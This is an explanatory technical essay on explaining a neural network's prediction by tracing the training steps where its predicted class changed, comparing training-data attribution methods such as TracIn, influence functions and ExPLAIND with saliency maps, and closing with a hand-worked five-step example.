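# Explaining a neural network's prediction by finding where in training its predicted class changed

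## The method and the question it raises

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most methods for explaining a particular prediction examine the finished network, but another approach traces the prediction back through training. Developers usually save copies of a network as it trains, and an analyst who has those copies can run the same photograph through each one. The finished network may label the photograph a truck, while earlier copies labelled it a car and still earlier ones a ship. The analyst can then locate the steps at which the label changed and estimate which training examples contributed most to the change. Whether this history is more informative than an explanation of the finished network depends on what the analyst wants to know.

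### How a prediction changes class during training

The network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. *L3 linear classification annotated*, a set of lecture slides by Batra, gives an example with a four-pixel image and the classes cat, dog and ship. Each class has four weights, one per pixel, and its score is the sum of the pixel values multiplied by their weights, plus a constant. The cat score is −96.8, the dog score is 437.9, and the ship score is in between, so the prediction is dog. A deep network does far more computation between the pixels and the scores, but it also predicts the class with the highest score. The margin between two classes is one class's score minus the other's (534.7 for dog over cat), and the preference between them changes when the margin crosses zero.

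Training adjusts the network's weights, which normally start out random. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch, which is a small set of labelled examples. The loss is a number that is large when the scores favour the wrong classes. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run takes thousands of steps or more. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights at a given step.

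All inputs share the same weights, so a training step on a batch of ship images also shifts the class scores of a truck image that is not in the batch. The truck image's margins drift up and down from batch to batch. If its truck and car scores are nearly equal, a small shift is enough to swap their order, and a later batch can swap them back. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses "forgetting event" for when the network classifies an image correctly at one epoch and incorrectly at the next. The predicted class can also change from wrong to right, or from one wrong class to another.

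The number of changes an observer finds depends heavily on how often they check the network's predictions. Pache and van Rossum (2026), in *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits and checked every training example at every step. Some examples switched between right and wrong hundreds of times, mostly early in training. Examples that the network misread at least once when their turn in training came averaged 216 switches, and the others averaged 34. Pache and van Rossum also checked each example only when its own turn came, once per epoch for five epochs. In that record, just 18.2% of the misread examples ever went from right to wrong. Their training rule updated the weights only on examples that the network had misread at some point, so the exact counts may not carry over to ordinary training. But the gap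 between the two records suggests that an observer who uses only a handful of checkpoints can miss many changes.

### The procedure

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a tracked input, the single input whose prediction the analyst wants to explain.
2. Run it through every checkpoint and record its score for each class.
3. Mark the class changes, meaning the places where the predicted class differs from one checkpoint to the next. The last class change is the one after which the prediction keeps its final class.
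4. Narrow each change to a training step, either by saving checkpoints more often or by replaying training from the checkpoint just before it.
5. Rank the training examples in that interval by influence, which is the estimated effect of a training example on the loss or score of the tracked input.
6. Show the sequence of classes, with the top-ranked examples beside each change.

Marking the changes is easy, and researchers already do something similar for another purpose. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on when a classifier should decline to answer, records whether the class predicted for each input at each checkpoint disagrees with the final class. It then uses a weighted sum of the disagreements to decide which inputs to reject. The last class change in such a record comes just after the last checkpoint that disagrees. However, if a prediction leaves its class and returns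 between two checkpoints, the record shows neither change.

Narrowing a change to a single training step requires either care or a lot of storage. In *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, Pfahler and Morik (2022) stored every weight update of an image classifier. The model took up 129 megabytes, and its 11,685 updates took up 1.5 terabytes. Producing one explanation took ten minutes, mostly because the computer had to read all the updates back from disk.

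Replaying a short stretch of training needs far less storage, but the replay has to use the same batches in the same order and do the same arithmetic. The arithmetic is hard to match because computers round nearly every result, so the last digits of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and different chips add in different orders. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that the "deterministic mode" in common training software fixes this only for repeat runs on the same machine. Their language model, with 1.6 billion weights, has a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fixed order for every sum and every batch, so an outsider can replay any single step on different hardware and get identical weights. Most published models lack these features. The problem is worse for class changes because they happen where the margin is close to zero, so a tiny numerical difference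 can move the change to another step or remove it.

The ranking step belongs to training data attribution, the field that estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Even when the exact step is known, its update combines the effects of all the examples in the batch. Pfahler and Morik therefore trained on batches from a single class, so that they could at least attribute each step to a class. Xu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Influence Tracker*, come closest to what the procedure needs. They save the batch, step size and weights at each step, then estimate how differently the network would have changed between any two chosen steps if one example had been absent. They found that an example's influence early in training correlates only weakly with its influence late in training. A ranking over the whole run could therefore put quite different examples on top than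 a ranking within the interval around a change, which is a good reason to use the interval.

When the saved checkpoints are far apart, the ranking needs a further approximation. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats all the examples between two checkpoints as if training had used them at the earlier one. This makes the method usable on published training runs, but the network's weights change between checkpoints, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make influence estimates less accurate.

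The analyst also has to choose which quantity to measure influence on. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed the exact effects of a one-step update on a simple classifier of clothing pictures. Ranking training examples by their effect on the loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on a class score or on what they call a hard margin. A "soft" margin gave the same order as the loss, but only because it is a rescaled version of the loss. Because these effects were exact, approximation error can't account for the difference. A prediction changes class when the margin between the old class and the new one crosses zero, so that margin is the natural quantity to measure, but many attribution tools measure the loss by default.

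### Explanations that use only the finished network

A final-model explanation uses the finished network, with or without the training data, but no intermediate checkpoints. Three kinds of final-model explanation are the main alternatives to a training history.

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much the prediction depended on it, and for images the result is a heatmap. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced maps that highlight the areas of one image that matter for one class. These maps are quick to compute and easy to read, but according to the overview *xAI-CV* (2025), small amounts of noise can change them, and a highlighted patch doesn't show whether the network responded to a bird's beak or just a bright area. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a worse problem with some maps. When a network's learned weights were replaced with random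 ones, layer by layer, plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not, so they can hardly explain what the network had learned. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) applies the same test to mammogram classifiers and also checks whether removing the highest-scoring pixels lowers the network's score more than removing the lowest-scoring ones.

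Influence functions explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by training again without the example. Influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating how the finished weights would shift if the example counted slightly less. For a simple digit classifier, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched real retraining. The match is less reliable for deep networks, where the usual calculations can track a different quantity from leave-one-out retraining, according to the literature reviewed in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026). Ranking training examples by estimated influence can still be useful. *Detecting labeling bias using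 influence functions* (2026) describes classifiers whose training data included deliberately wrong labels. For one misread digit, all ten of the most harmful training examples had wrong labels. For one chest X-ray, three of the ten did, which is much weaker evidence because a fifth of all the training labels were wrong.

The third rival method shows the nearest training examples, meaning those the finished network represents most like the input. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also predicts from those neighbours, keeping the original network's accuracy while using only a few examples. But a similar example may not be influential. Koh and Liang show a training image of a 7 that made their model less confident that a test image was a 7. The model treated the two images as very different, and comparing their pixels did not reveal the harmful effect.

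### Two questions

Pfahler and Morik observe that explanation methods usually answer the question "Why did the model compute this output?" They propose extending it to "Why did the model *learn* to compute this output?" For a photograph of a truck, a saliency map might answer the first question by highlighting the wheels. Pfahler and Morik's method addresses the second by splitting each layer's output among the training steps. It showed that training pictures of cars strongly influenced the middle layers.

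Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the same distinction and argue that the first question is scientifically limited. Their best example is neurons that respond to a single class, which researchers had hoped would make networks readable. Later work found that these neurons hurt performance, and then that they were left over from early training. Anyone who studied only the finished network could easily have mistaken them for part of how it works. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the distinction to circuits, which are sets of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One can ask how a circuit produces an output or how it formed.

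The two questions don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of method. Influence functions use only the finished network, but they also try to trace a prediction to its training data. Checkpoints add timing, by showing which examples mattered at which step and what the network predicted before. Knowing how training led to a prediction may still not explain what the network bases it on now. Suppose the truck's predicted class last changed at step 4,000 of 10,000. Over the next 6,000 steps, the network may have come to rely on different features for the same answer, so the examples that first changed its prediction to "truck" may have little to do with the features it ends up using. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) try to connect the two questions by dividing a prediction among training steps, examples and individual weights at once.

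### Three senses of "more informative"

A training history could be more informative than an explanation of the final model by better predicting what happens if training is altered. If it identifies twenty examples as the cause of a class change, then training again without them should delay or prevent the change, or alter the final answer, more than leaving out twenty examples from a rival method's list. This test is demanding because the identified examples may have pushed the margin across zero in the original run even though, without them, other examples would have done so fifty steps later. Biderman and colleagues note that how each example affected one particular run is a different question from what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again, and that researchers often confuse the two.

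The method could also reveal something that the final model does not show. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, provide an unusually clean example, although it concerns a language model's loss and not a class change. They trained pairs of small models that were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when each model in a pair received a different passage of text in one row of a 256-row batch. Fifty steps later, the model that had received a passage had a loss on it about 0.04 lower than its counterpart's, in all eight pairs and for both passages tested. By the end of training, they could detect no difference. For one passage, this is good evidence that the effect faded, because the experiment could have detected a difference of 0.025. For the other, the smallest detectable difference was 0.079, larger than the original effect, so the null result is only weak evidence that the effect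 faded.

The case also shows that these two senses can differ. The checkpoints show that the network learned the passage, but leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to how well the finished model predicted it. Many facts about any training run no longer show in the final weights, and most of them are probably irrelevant to the prediction someone wants explained.

Finally, a history could help a person predict the model's answers. The usual test is a user study in which people see an explanation and then guess the network's answers on new inputs. A long history may make this harder, since people have to predict the finished network and not its earlier versions. But it could plausibly help. Pache and van Rossum interpret frequent switching as a sign that an input lies close to the boundary between classes. Someone who sees that the network classified the truck as a car until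 late in training would then have some reason to expect mistakes on similar trucks.

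## Dividing a change in the prediction among training examples

Ranking the training examples behind a class change requires a rule for dividing the change among them. This is possible because training is a long series of small steps, each of which combines contributions from the examples in its batch. Some rules reproduce the total change exactly, while others only approximate it. Depending on the rule, an example's contribution can mean its immediate effect on the margin or the difference its absence would have made later.

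### One step on one example

Suppose training uses plain gradient descent and takes a step on a single example z. The gradient of a quantity is a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast the quantity rises as that weight rises. The training program multiplies the gradient of z's loss, ∇ℓ(z, θ), by a small step size η and subtracts the result from the weights θ:

θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Let m(θ) be the tracked input's margin, for example the truck score minus the car score. When the weights move a little, the margin changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient and the move. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) Putting the training step in place of the move gives:

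m(θ′) − m(θ) ≈ −η ∇m(θ) · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The margin's gradient shows which weights the choice between truck and car is sensitive to. The loss gradient shows which weights the step on z changes, and by how much. If the two gradients involve different weights, their dot product is close to zero, and the step hardly affects the margin even if z has a large loss. Training moves against the loss gradient, so the step lowers the margin if the gradients point in similar directions and raises it, favouring "truck", if they point in opposite directions.

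Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits this effect further. Ren follows the logarithm of each class's probability for one input after a step on another, and writes the change as the step size times a product of three terms:

- The prediction gap is the difference between the probabilities that the network gives z and z's label. It is nearly zero once the network has confidently learned z.
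- The similarity term consists of dot products between the gradients of the two inputs' class scores. It measures how far a change that moves one input's scores also moves the other's.
- The normalisation term subtracts a weighted average from the change in every class, because the probabilities must still add up to one.

Ren illustrates this with handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but barely changed it for an image of a 0. So a correctly labelled example can push a similar input towards the wrong class.

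The margin is the difference between two log-probabilities, and the same average is subtracted from both, so the normalisation term cancels. An example's effect on the margin then depends on the similarity and the gap. The effect on a class change is therefore large if the network treats the example as similar to the tracked input and has not yet learned it well. A near-duplicate of the truck photograph that the network already classifies with confidence contributes almost nothing at that step, although a nearest-neighbour explanation would rank it first.

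The formula is approximate because the margin's gradient changes as the weights move. The error grows roughly with the square of the step size. Ren considers it negligible over one or a few steps, but accepts that it can matter over a long training run.

Methods that follow the tracked input's loss can miss a class change, because the usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose the correct class is truck, and the network gives ship 45%, car 44% and truck 11%. If a step changes these to 44%, 45% and 11%, the prediction changes from ship to car but the loss stays the same. The loss can also fall a lot without a class change. With two classes, the loss falls whenever the correct class's margin rises, so at a single step the loss and the margin rank the training examples in the same order. With more classes, the analyst has to follow the margin between the old class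 and the new one.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up such effects over a training run. The ideal version assumes that each step uses a single example. The influence of an example z is the total reduction in the tracked input's loss over the steps that use z. Since each step counts toward only one example, the influences of all the examples add up to the whole fall in the loss over training.

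The ideal version requires the analyst to choose the tracked input before training starts. TracIn avoids this by replacing each recorded change with the first-order formula. For a tracked input x, the influence of z is a sum over the steps t that used z:

TracIn(z, x) = Σ η ∇ℓ(x, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

A positive score means that z reduced the tracked input's loss. To track a margin instead, the analyst replaces ∇ℓ(x, θₜ) with −∇m(θₜ), so a positive score means that z raised the margin.

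Real training uses batches. The gradient of a batch of b examples is the average of their separate gradients, so the first-order formula gives each example 1/b times its own dot product. The exact change in the loss is harder to divide, because moving the weights in two directions at once can have a different effect from the sum of the two separate moves. Garima and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide it. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) applies a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Its more accurate version includes a term for every pair of examples in the batch and needs one extra gradient computation per step.

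Garima and colleagues checked the first-order formula on a digit classifier with 240,000 weights. For 100 test images, they compared the formula's total for each batch with the actual change in loss. The correlation was high, at 0.978, but they had lowered the step size in their digit experiments, which makes the approximation more accurate. The check also covers only the total for each batch, so it can't show whether the split among the examples is right.

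TracIn still needs the weights at every step. A cheaper version, TracInCP, uses only the saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, x) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(x, θᵢ) · ∇ℓ(z, θᵢ), summed over checkpoints i

This version assumes that training visits each example exactly once between one checkpoint and the next, with a constant step size. It measures each visit's effect at the first checkpoint after the visit. The assumption holds if the developer saves a checkpoint at the end of every epoch. But if the truck's predicted class changes halfway through an epoch, TracInCP cannot distinguish the examples that training visited before the change from those it visited afterwards, and the later ones cannot have caused it. The formula also gives scores to examples that were never in the training set. Garima and colleagues interpret such a score as the influence the example would have had if training had visited it at those checkpoints.

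They also suggest that ignoring the order of the examples is in one sense an improvement, because another run would use a different order. Ignoring the order is reasonable for someone who wants to know which data matter in general, but it discards information that an analyst needs to explain a class change in one run.

Garima and colleagues recommend saving more checkpoints where the loss is falling quickly, because gradients are tiny once training has converged. In their digit experiment, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with full TracIn than scores from the last checkpoint did. This is modest evidence that measurements on the finished network poorly reflect what happened earlier in training.

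### Influence functions and lasting effects

The influence functions of Koh and Liang combine the same two kinds of gradient in a different way:

I(z, x) = −∇ℓ(x, θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the trained weights, and H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient for each weight changes as each weight moves. The formula estimates how the tracked input's loss would change if z counted slightly more in training. Dividing the result by −n, where n is the number of training examples, estimates the effect of removing z. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other examples. If those examples barely constrain the weights in some direction, removing z can shift them far in that direction.

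This formula doesn't include any training steps. Its derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Under those assumptions, the path training takes doesn't matter, because every run ends with the same parameters. Deep networks satisfy neither assumption, which is one reason their influence scores can be unstable. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) shows the effect of leaving out the training steps by comparing the removal of an example from only the last epoch with its removal from every epoch. The influence function gave the same score in both cases.

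TracIn and leave-one-out estimates also differ in how they treat duplicates. If the training set contains two copies of a photograph, deleting one may leave the prediction almost unchanged, so an accurate leave-one-out estimate is close to zero for each copy. TracIn credits each copy with the effect of the training steps that used it. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage of TracIn, because the copies are influential together. But the leave-one-out estimate is better for predicting what would happen if only one copy were removed.

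TracIn has its own blind spot. A step on z changes the weights, and those weights affect the gradients at every later step. TracIn credits these knock-on effects to the later examples. A method called SGD-influence, from 2019, credits them to z. Applied to the margin at a later step s, it estimates that leaving z out of step t would have changed the margin by:

η ∇m(θₛ) · (I − ηHₛ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηHₜ₊₁) ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

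Each bracket estimates how one step between t and s shrinks, enlarges or redirects the original change in the weights. The identity matrix I leaves the change as it was, and the term containing the Hessian of that step's batch corrects it. Without the brackets, the formula compares a gradient from step t with one from step s.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested this kind of estimate by retraining networks with one example missing from one step and everything else unchanged. They trained the networks with AdamW, the optimiser used for most modern models, whereas SGD-influence is derived for plain gradient descent. For the language model GPT-2 at a medium step size, the rank correlation between the estimated and real effects (where 1 means the two orders match perfectly) was 0.43, and it rose to 0.83 when they rederived the formula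 for AdamW.

The AdamW formula did not work well in every case. For a digit classifier with a large step size, the correlation was 0.015 with the old formula and 0.09 with the new one, so neither ranking was much use. With a step size a hundred times smaller, the new formula's correlation was 0.79. Deng and colleagues found that the error also builds up over the steps between omitting an example and the end of training. Estimates of an example's effect on a class change fifty steps later should therefore be more reliable than estimates of its effect on the finished network thousands of steps later. They measured the loss at the end of training, though, so their results don't confirm this for a margin partway through.

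Attribution software has started to account for the optimiser. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a library for large language models, can convert each example's gradient into the update that Adam or AdamW would make from it, then compare that update with the tracked input's gradient.

### Splitting the finished weights by training step

Pfahler and Morik divide the finished network's computation instead of the changes in its output. They start from the fact that a network's final weights are a sum of all the updates from training. (Strictly, the updates add up to the final weights minus the random starting weights, which their equations leave out.) A linear layer multiplies its input h by a table of weights W, so its output splits into one part per step:

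W h = Δ₁h + Δ₂h + … + Δₜh

Each Δ is the change that one training step made to that layer's weights. Pfahler and Morik score a step by taking the dot product of Δh, the step's contribution to the layer's output, and Wh, the layer's final output. A high score means that the step contributed strongly in the direction of the final output. If every step used only one example, adding up the scores of all the steps that used a given example would give its total contribution.

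The input h comes from the finished network, so the method credits an update from step 100 with its effect on features that the lower layers may have learned to produce only at step 5,000. As a result, the parts up to step 100 don't add up to the scores that the network gave the truck at step 100. The method can therefore show where the final representation came from, but not how the prediction developed or when its class changed.

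Each stored update combined a whole batch of images, so Pfahler and Morik divided the resulting change in the prediction equally among them. The results were unusable with ordinary batches, which mix classes. Batches from a single class gave better results but caused a problem with batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale each internal feature to a standard average and spread across the batch. In a batch of trucks, this would exaggerate small differences between trucks and remove much of what distinguishes them from other classes. Pfahler and Morik therefore added "ghost samples" from every class, which help set the average and spread but do not count towards the loss. Each batch of 128 images contained 40 ghost samples, four from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The network was VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed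 by three fully connected ones. It reached 82% accuracy on test images, which Pfahler and Morik acknowledge is below the state of the art. Because their method relies on this unusual training procedure, an analyst can't use it on a network that someone else has already trained in the normal way.

In some layers, the most influential images all came from the predicted class, but in the 14th layer they sometimes came from many classes. Pfahler and Morik traced this to very large updates at the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing. A more convincing result came from a network that classified graphs of protein interactions. In all but the last two layers, the contributions from different classes looked almost the same, which suggested that most of the layers were unnecessary. Pfahler and Morik then trained a version with a single graph layer, which reached 71% accuracy,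 compared with 71.5% for the original. The decomposition had led to a correct prediction, though about the network's design rather than any one input.

Batches can now mix classes. *Traceprop* (2026) points out that ordinary training software already computes what is needed for each example's gradient and then discards it. For a linear layer, the gradient is the product of the layer's inputs and the error signals sent back through the network. *Traceprop* keeps compressed versions of these products during training, so the examples' gradients can be separated even in a mixed batch. They separate less cleanly with batch normalisation, because each image's scores then depend on the other images in the batch.

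### An exact division

The first-order formula uses the margin's gradient only at the start of a step, although that gradient changes as the weights move. The training examples' gradients stay fixed during the step because the training program computes them once and uses them throughout. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) used this difference to derive an exact formula in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. They average the tracked input's gradient along a straight line from the old weights to the new ones, then take the dot product of this average with each example's fixed gradient. The results add up to exactly the change in the network's output. The formula's measure of similarity is called the exact path kernel. Bell and colleagues found that, with the step sizes common in practice, using only the gradient at the start of each step introduces significant error.

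The total is exact, but there may be more than one correct way to divide it. The straight line treats all the examples in a batch as acting at the same time, and it splits the joint effect of any two examples almost equally between them. An analyst could instead apply the same gradients one after another, which would produce the same new weights and the same total change but give the examples different shares. An advantage of the straight line is that the shares don't depend on an arbitrary order.

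ExPLAIND, the framework of Eichin and colleagues, extends the exact formula to AdamW. This optimiser moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, which is called momentum. It also divides each weight's movement by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Finally, it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. For the margin, the exact change at step s is:

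m(θₛ₊₁) − m(θₛ) = −Σₖ gₛ · uₛ,ₖ − gₛ · ηλθₛ

Here gₛ is the margin's gradient, averaged along the line between the old and new weights, and uₛ,ₖ is training example k's part of the update. The last term is the effect of weight decay with strength λ.

With momentum, uₛ,ₖ includes k's gradients from every earlier step that used k, each measured at the weights the network had at the time. Each gradient's contribution shrinks by a constant factor per step. With the common factor of 0.9, the current batch makes up only 10% of the running average, the one before it makes up 9%, and the last seven together make up just over half. So if the truck's class changes at step 4,000, most of the change in its prediction at that step may have come from examples outside that step's batch, and an analyst who inspects only that batch could easily name the wrong examples.

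The weight-decay term belongs to no training example, and it can be large. Eichin and colleagues studied a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It had memorised its training examples by about step 800, but its accuracy on new sums was still near zero then and reached 100% at step 1,939. In the final phase, weight decay had more total influence on the predictions than the training examples did. This is probably an extreme case, because the experiment used very strong weight decay. Still, a list of training examples would leave out much of the explanation for a class change late in that run.

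ExPLAIND treats AdamW's running measure of gradient size as given. If one example had been missing, that measure would have been slightly different, and so would the movement caused by every other example. No example's share of the actual change in the prediction includes this effect, so the shares don't directly estimate what would have happened without an example.

A computer can only approximate the average gradient, by measuring the gradient at a limited number of points along the line. Eichin and colleagues tested whether the parts still added up to the network's real predictions. With 10 points per step, the sums reproduced 99.7% of the classifications of a network that distinguished cats from dogs, 99.8% of a digit classifier's, and 74.8% of the modular-addition transformer's. With 100 points, they reproduced every classification for all three networks. The transformer's result is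 a reason for caution about methods that use less computation, such as TracIn, which uses a single point per step.

An analyst may not need every step. Eichin and colleagues trained the digit classifier for five epochs and ranked the steps by how much each one changed the loss on a separate batch of images. When they kept only the top 60% of steps, the sums still gave nearly the same predictions as the full network. But a step that matters little on average may still matter for one tracked input, so the discarded steps could include the one where the truck's class changed.

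The full decomposition has one number for every combination of training step, weight, training example and output. For the modular-addition transformer, with 4,000 training examples, 115 outputs and 1,939 steps, this is about 890 million numbers per weight for a single tracked input. Few analysts would store all of this, because they can add up the numbers as they go. To measure each example's effect on one margin over 50 steps, an analyst needs to keep only 4,000 running totals, one per training example.

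Missing checkpoints are harder to work around. When two checkpoints are far apart, the optimiser's saved state combines the gradients into a single running average, and no one can recover each example's exact contribution from it. Eichin and colleagues had this problem with EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights and 37 available checkpoints. They drew a new batch with the same mix of languages as the original batches and simulated one update from each checkpoint. The examples' contributions added up almost perfectly to the simulated change in loss. But this shows what such a batch would have done at each checkpoint, not what the original training data did.

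### An account of one class change

The exact formula holds for each step separately, so an analyst can add it up over any stretch of training. It also works for the difference between two class scores. Neither of Eichin and colleagues' case studies examines a single class change, but together these two properties give an account of one. Suppose the prediction is "car" at step s and "truck" at step t. With m as the truck score minus the car score, the change in the margin is:

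m(θₜ) − m(θₛ) = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ + D

Each C is one training example's total contribution between the two steps, and D is the contribution of weight decay. The margin is negative at step s and positive at step t. Examples with a positive C pushed the prediction towards "truck", and those with a negative C pushed it away. If the photograph's predicted class had changed from ship to car earlier in training, that change would need a separate calculation, using the car score minus the ship score.

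The analyst has to choose where the interval starts, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the margin rises from −5 to −0.01 over 2,000 steps and then crosses zero in a single step. An account of the last step would include only the examples behind the final rise of about 0.01, although earlier examples produced nearly all of the increase. An account of all 2,000 steps would include those earlier examples, but also many contributions of opposite sign that cancelled out. With AdamW, even a short interval needs gradients from before it began, because momentum carries them into later updates.

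Even without an example that made a large positive contribution, other examples might have pushed the margin across zero and changed the class. Eichin and colleagues tested how well their ExPLAIND scores predict the effects of changing the training data. They retrained the cat-and-dog classifier on random halves of its training set and compared the new outputs with those predicted from the scores. The correlation was 0.06 for ExPLAIND and 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK, which here used only the finished network, so none of the three was much better than chance. On the digit classifier, ExPLAIND performed about as well as TracIn, and TRAK did better than both, except when each retraining left out only about 0.1% of the data, where ExPLAIND did best. Eichin and colleagues point out that their scores describe one particular run, while this test concerns the average over many runs. The test also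 used contributions from the whole of training. Scores from a short interval might predict a single class change better, but this experiment didn't test that.

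## A worked example with five training steps and three class changes

This example is small enough to check by hand and helps show what a class change reveals about the training examples behind a prediction. The numbers are invented. The classifier is linear, so the margin's gradient never changes and the first-order formula for dividing a change among training examples is exact. The discrepancies below are therefore not due to approximation error.

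### The five steps

The classifier separates cats from dogs. Each input is two numbers, and the classifier has one weight for each. The margin is w·x, the dot product of the weights and the input, and a positive margin means "cat". The tracked input is x = (1, 1) and the starting weights are (−0.6, 0), so the margin starts at −0.6 and the prediction is "dog".

Training uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y w·z)), where y is +1 if the training example z is a cat and −1 if it is a dog. Each batch contains one example, and the step size is 0.5. One step of gradient descent changes the weights to:

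w′ = w + 0.5 · y · q · z, where q = 1 / (1 + e^(y w·z))

Here q, the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, is the size of Ren's prediction gap.

The first step uses A = (1, 0), a cat. The classifier gives it a margin of −0.6, so q = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)) = 0.646. The first weight rises by 0.5 × 0.646 × 1 = 0.323, and the weights become (−0.277, 0). The tracked input's margin is now −0.277, and the prediction is still "dog". The other steps work in the same way:

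| Step | Training example | Weights after the step | Contribution to the margin | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (−0.600, 0) | none | −0.600 | dog |
| 1 | A = (1, 0), cat | (−0.277, 0) | +0.323 | −0.277 | dog |
| 2 | B = (0, 1), cat | (−0.277, 0.250) | +0.250 | −0.027 | dog |
| 3 | C = (0, 0.2), cat | (−0.277, 0.299) | +0.049 | +0.022 | cat |
| 4 | D = (0.4, 0), dog | (−0.372, 0.299) | −0.094 | −0.073 | dog |
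| 5 | A = (1, 0), cat | (−0.076, 0.299) | +0.296 | +0.223 | cat |

The predicted class changes at C, D and the second use of A. Apart from rounding, the contributions add up to the total rise in the margin, from −0.600 to +0.223.

### Presence, push and dependence

An analyst who looks at the steps where the class changed could make any of these claims about a training example:

- Presence: training used the example at the step where the class changed.
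- Push: the example moved the margin towards the new class.
- Dependence: the prediction would be different if training had not used the example.

The table shows the first two. Testing dependence requires leave-one-out retraining, which here means skipping every step that used the example:

| Example left out | Class change at which it was present | Total contribution | Final margin without it | Final prediction without it |
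|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | last | +0.619 | −0.389 | dog |
| B | none | +0.250 | −0.026 | dog |
| C | first | +0.049 | +0.174 | cat |
| D | second | −0.094 | +0.306 | cat |

C was present at the first class change and pushed the margin across zero, but it supplied only about 5% of the total upward movement, and the classifier still ends up predicting "cat" without it. B wasn't present at any of the class changes, but without it the final prediction is "dog". A list of only the examples present at the class changes would therefore include C and omit B.

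The last class change occurs at A, the example that made the largest contribution. Without A, the network would predict "dog". It is partly luck that the last change picks out the most important example. If training had skipped D, the class would have changed only once, at C, which supplied about 5% of the rise.

Claims about dependence also have to specify the outcome. The final class did not depend on C, but the class at step 3 did. Without C, the prediction would have stayed "dog" until step 5 and changed just once.

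Presence depends on the order of training. If C comes first and the other steps keep their order, the first class change falls on B, and the final margin is +0.218, almost the same as before. A class change therefore identifies which example changed the predicted class in only one order. Voting theorists have a similar problem with the "pivotal" voter, whose vote takes the total past the threshold. The order of voting is often arbitrary, so one standard measure of voting power counts how often each member would be pivotal across every possible order.

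The difference between push and dependence closely parallels a philosophical distinction that Hall draws in *Two Concepts of Causation*. Hall argues that the word "cause" covers both dependence, where one event would not have happened without another, and production, where one event helps to bring about another. Neither relation guarantees the other, and Hall thinks that definitions of causation by dependence alone fail for this reason. Contributions to the margin are closest to production, while leave-one-out retraining measures dependence.

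### Examples that could have replaced each other

Suppose training continues for a sixth step on B′, an exact copy of B. The final margin is now +0.436. It would be +0.218 without B and +0.223 without B′, so the prediction is "cat" in both cases. If both are removed, the prediction is "dog". B's contribution at step 2 is still +0.250, but the final class no longer depends on B because training on B′ is enough to keep the margin positive.

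The sixth step also makes A's second use unnecessary for the final class. The last class change still happens at step 5, but if training had skipped that step, the margin at step 6 would still have been positive, at +0.140. Leaving out A altogether still changes the answer to "dog", with a margin of −0.176. So the final class can depend on an example even when skipping the step where that example last changed the class would make no difference to the final class.

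*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. Adding B′ lowers B's responsibility for the final class from 1 to 1/2.

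They also discuss an example from Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Suzy's throw has a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy's has none. The election is a better comparison for B and B′, because B′ still raises the margin by 0.213 after the class has changed, whereas Billy's rock has no effect once the bottle is broken.

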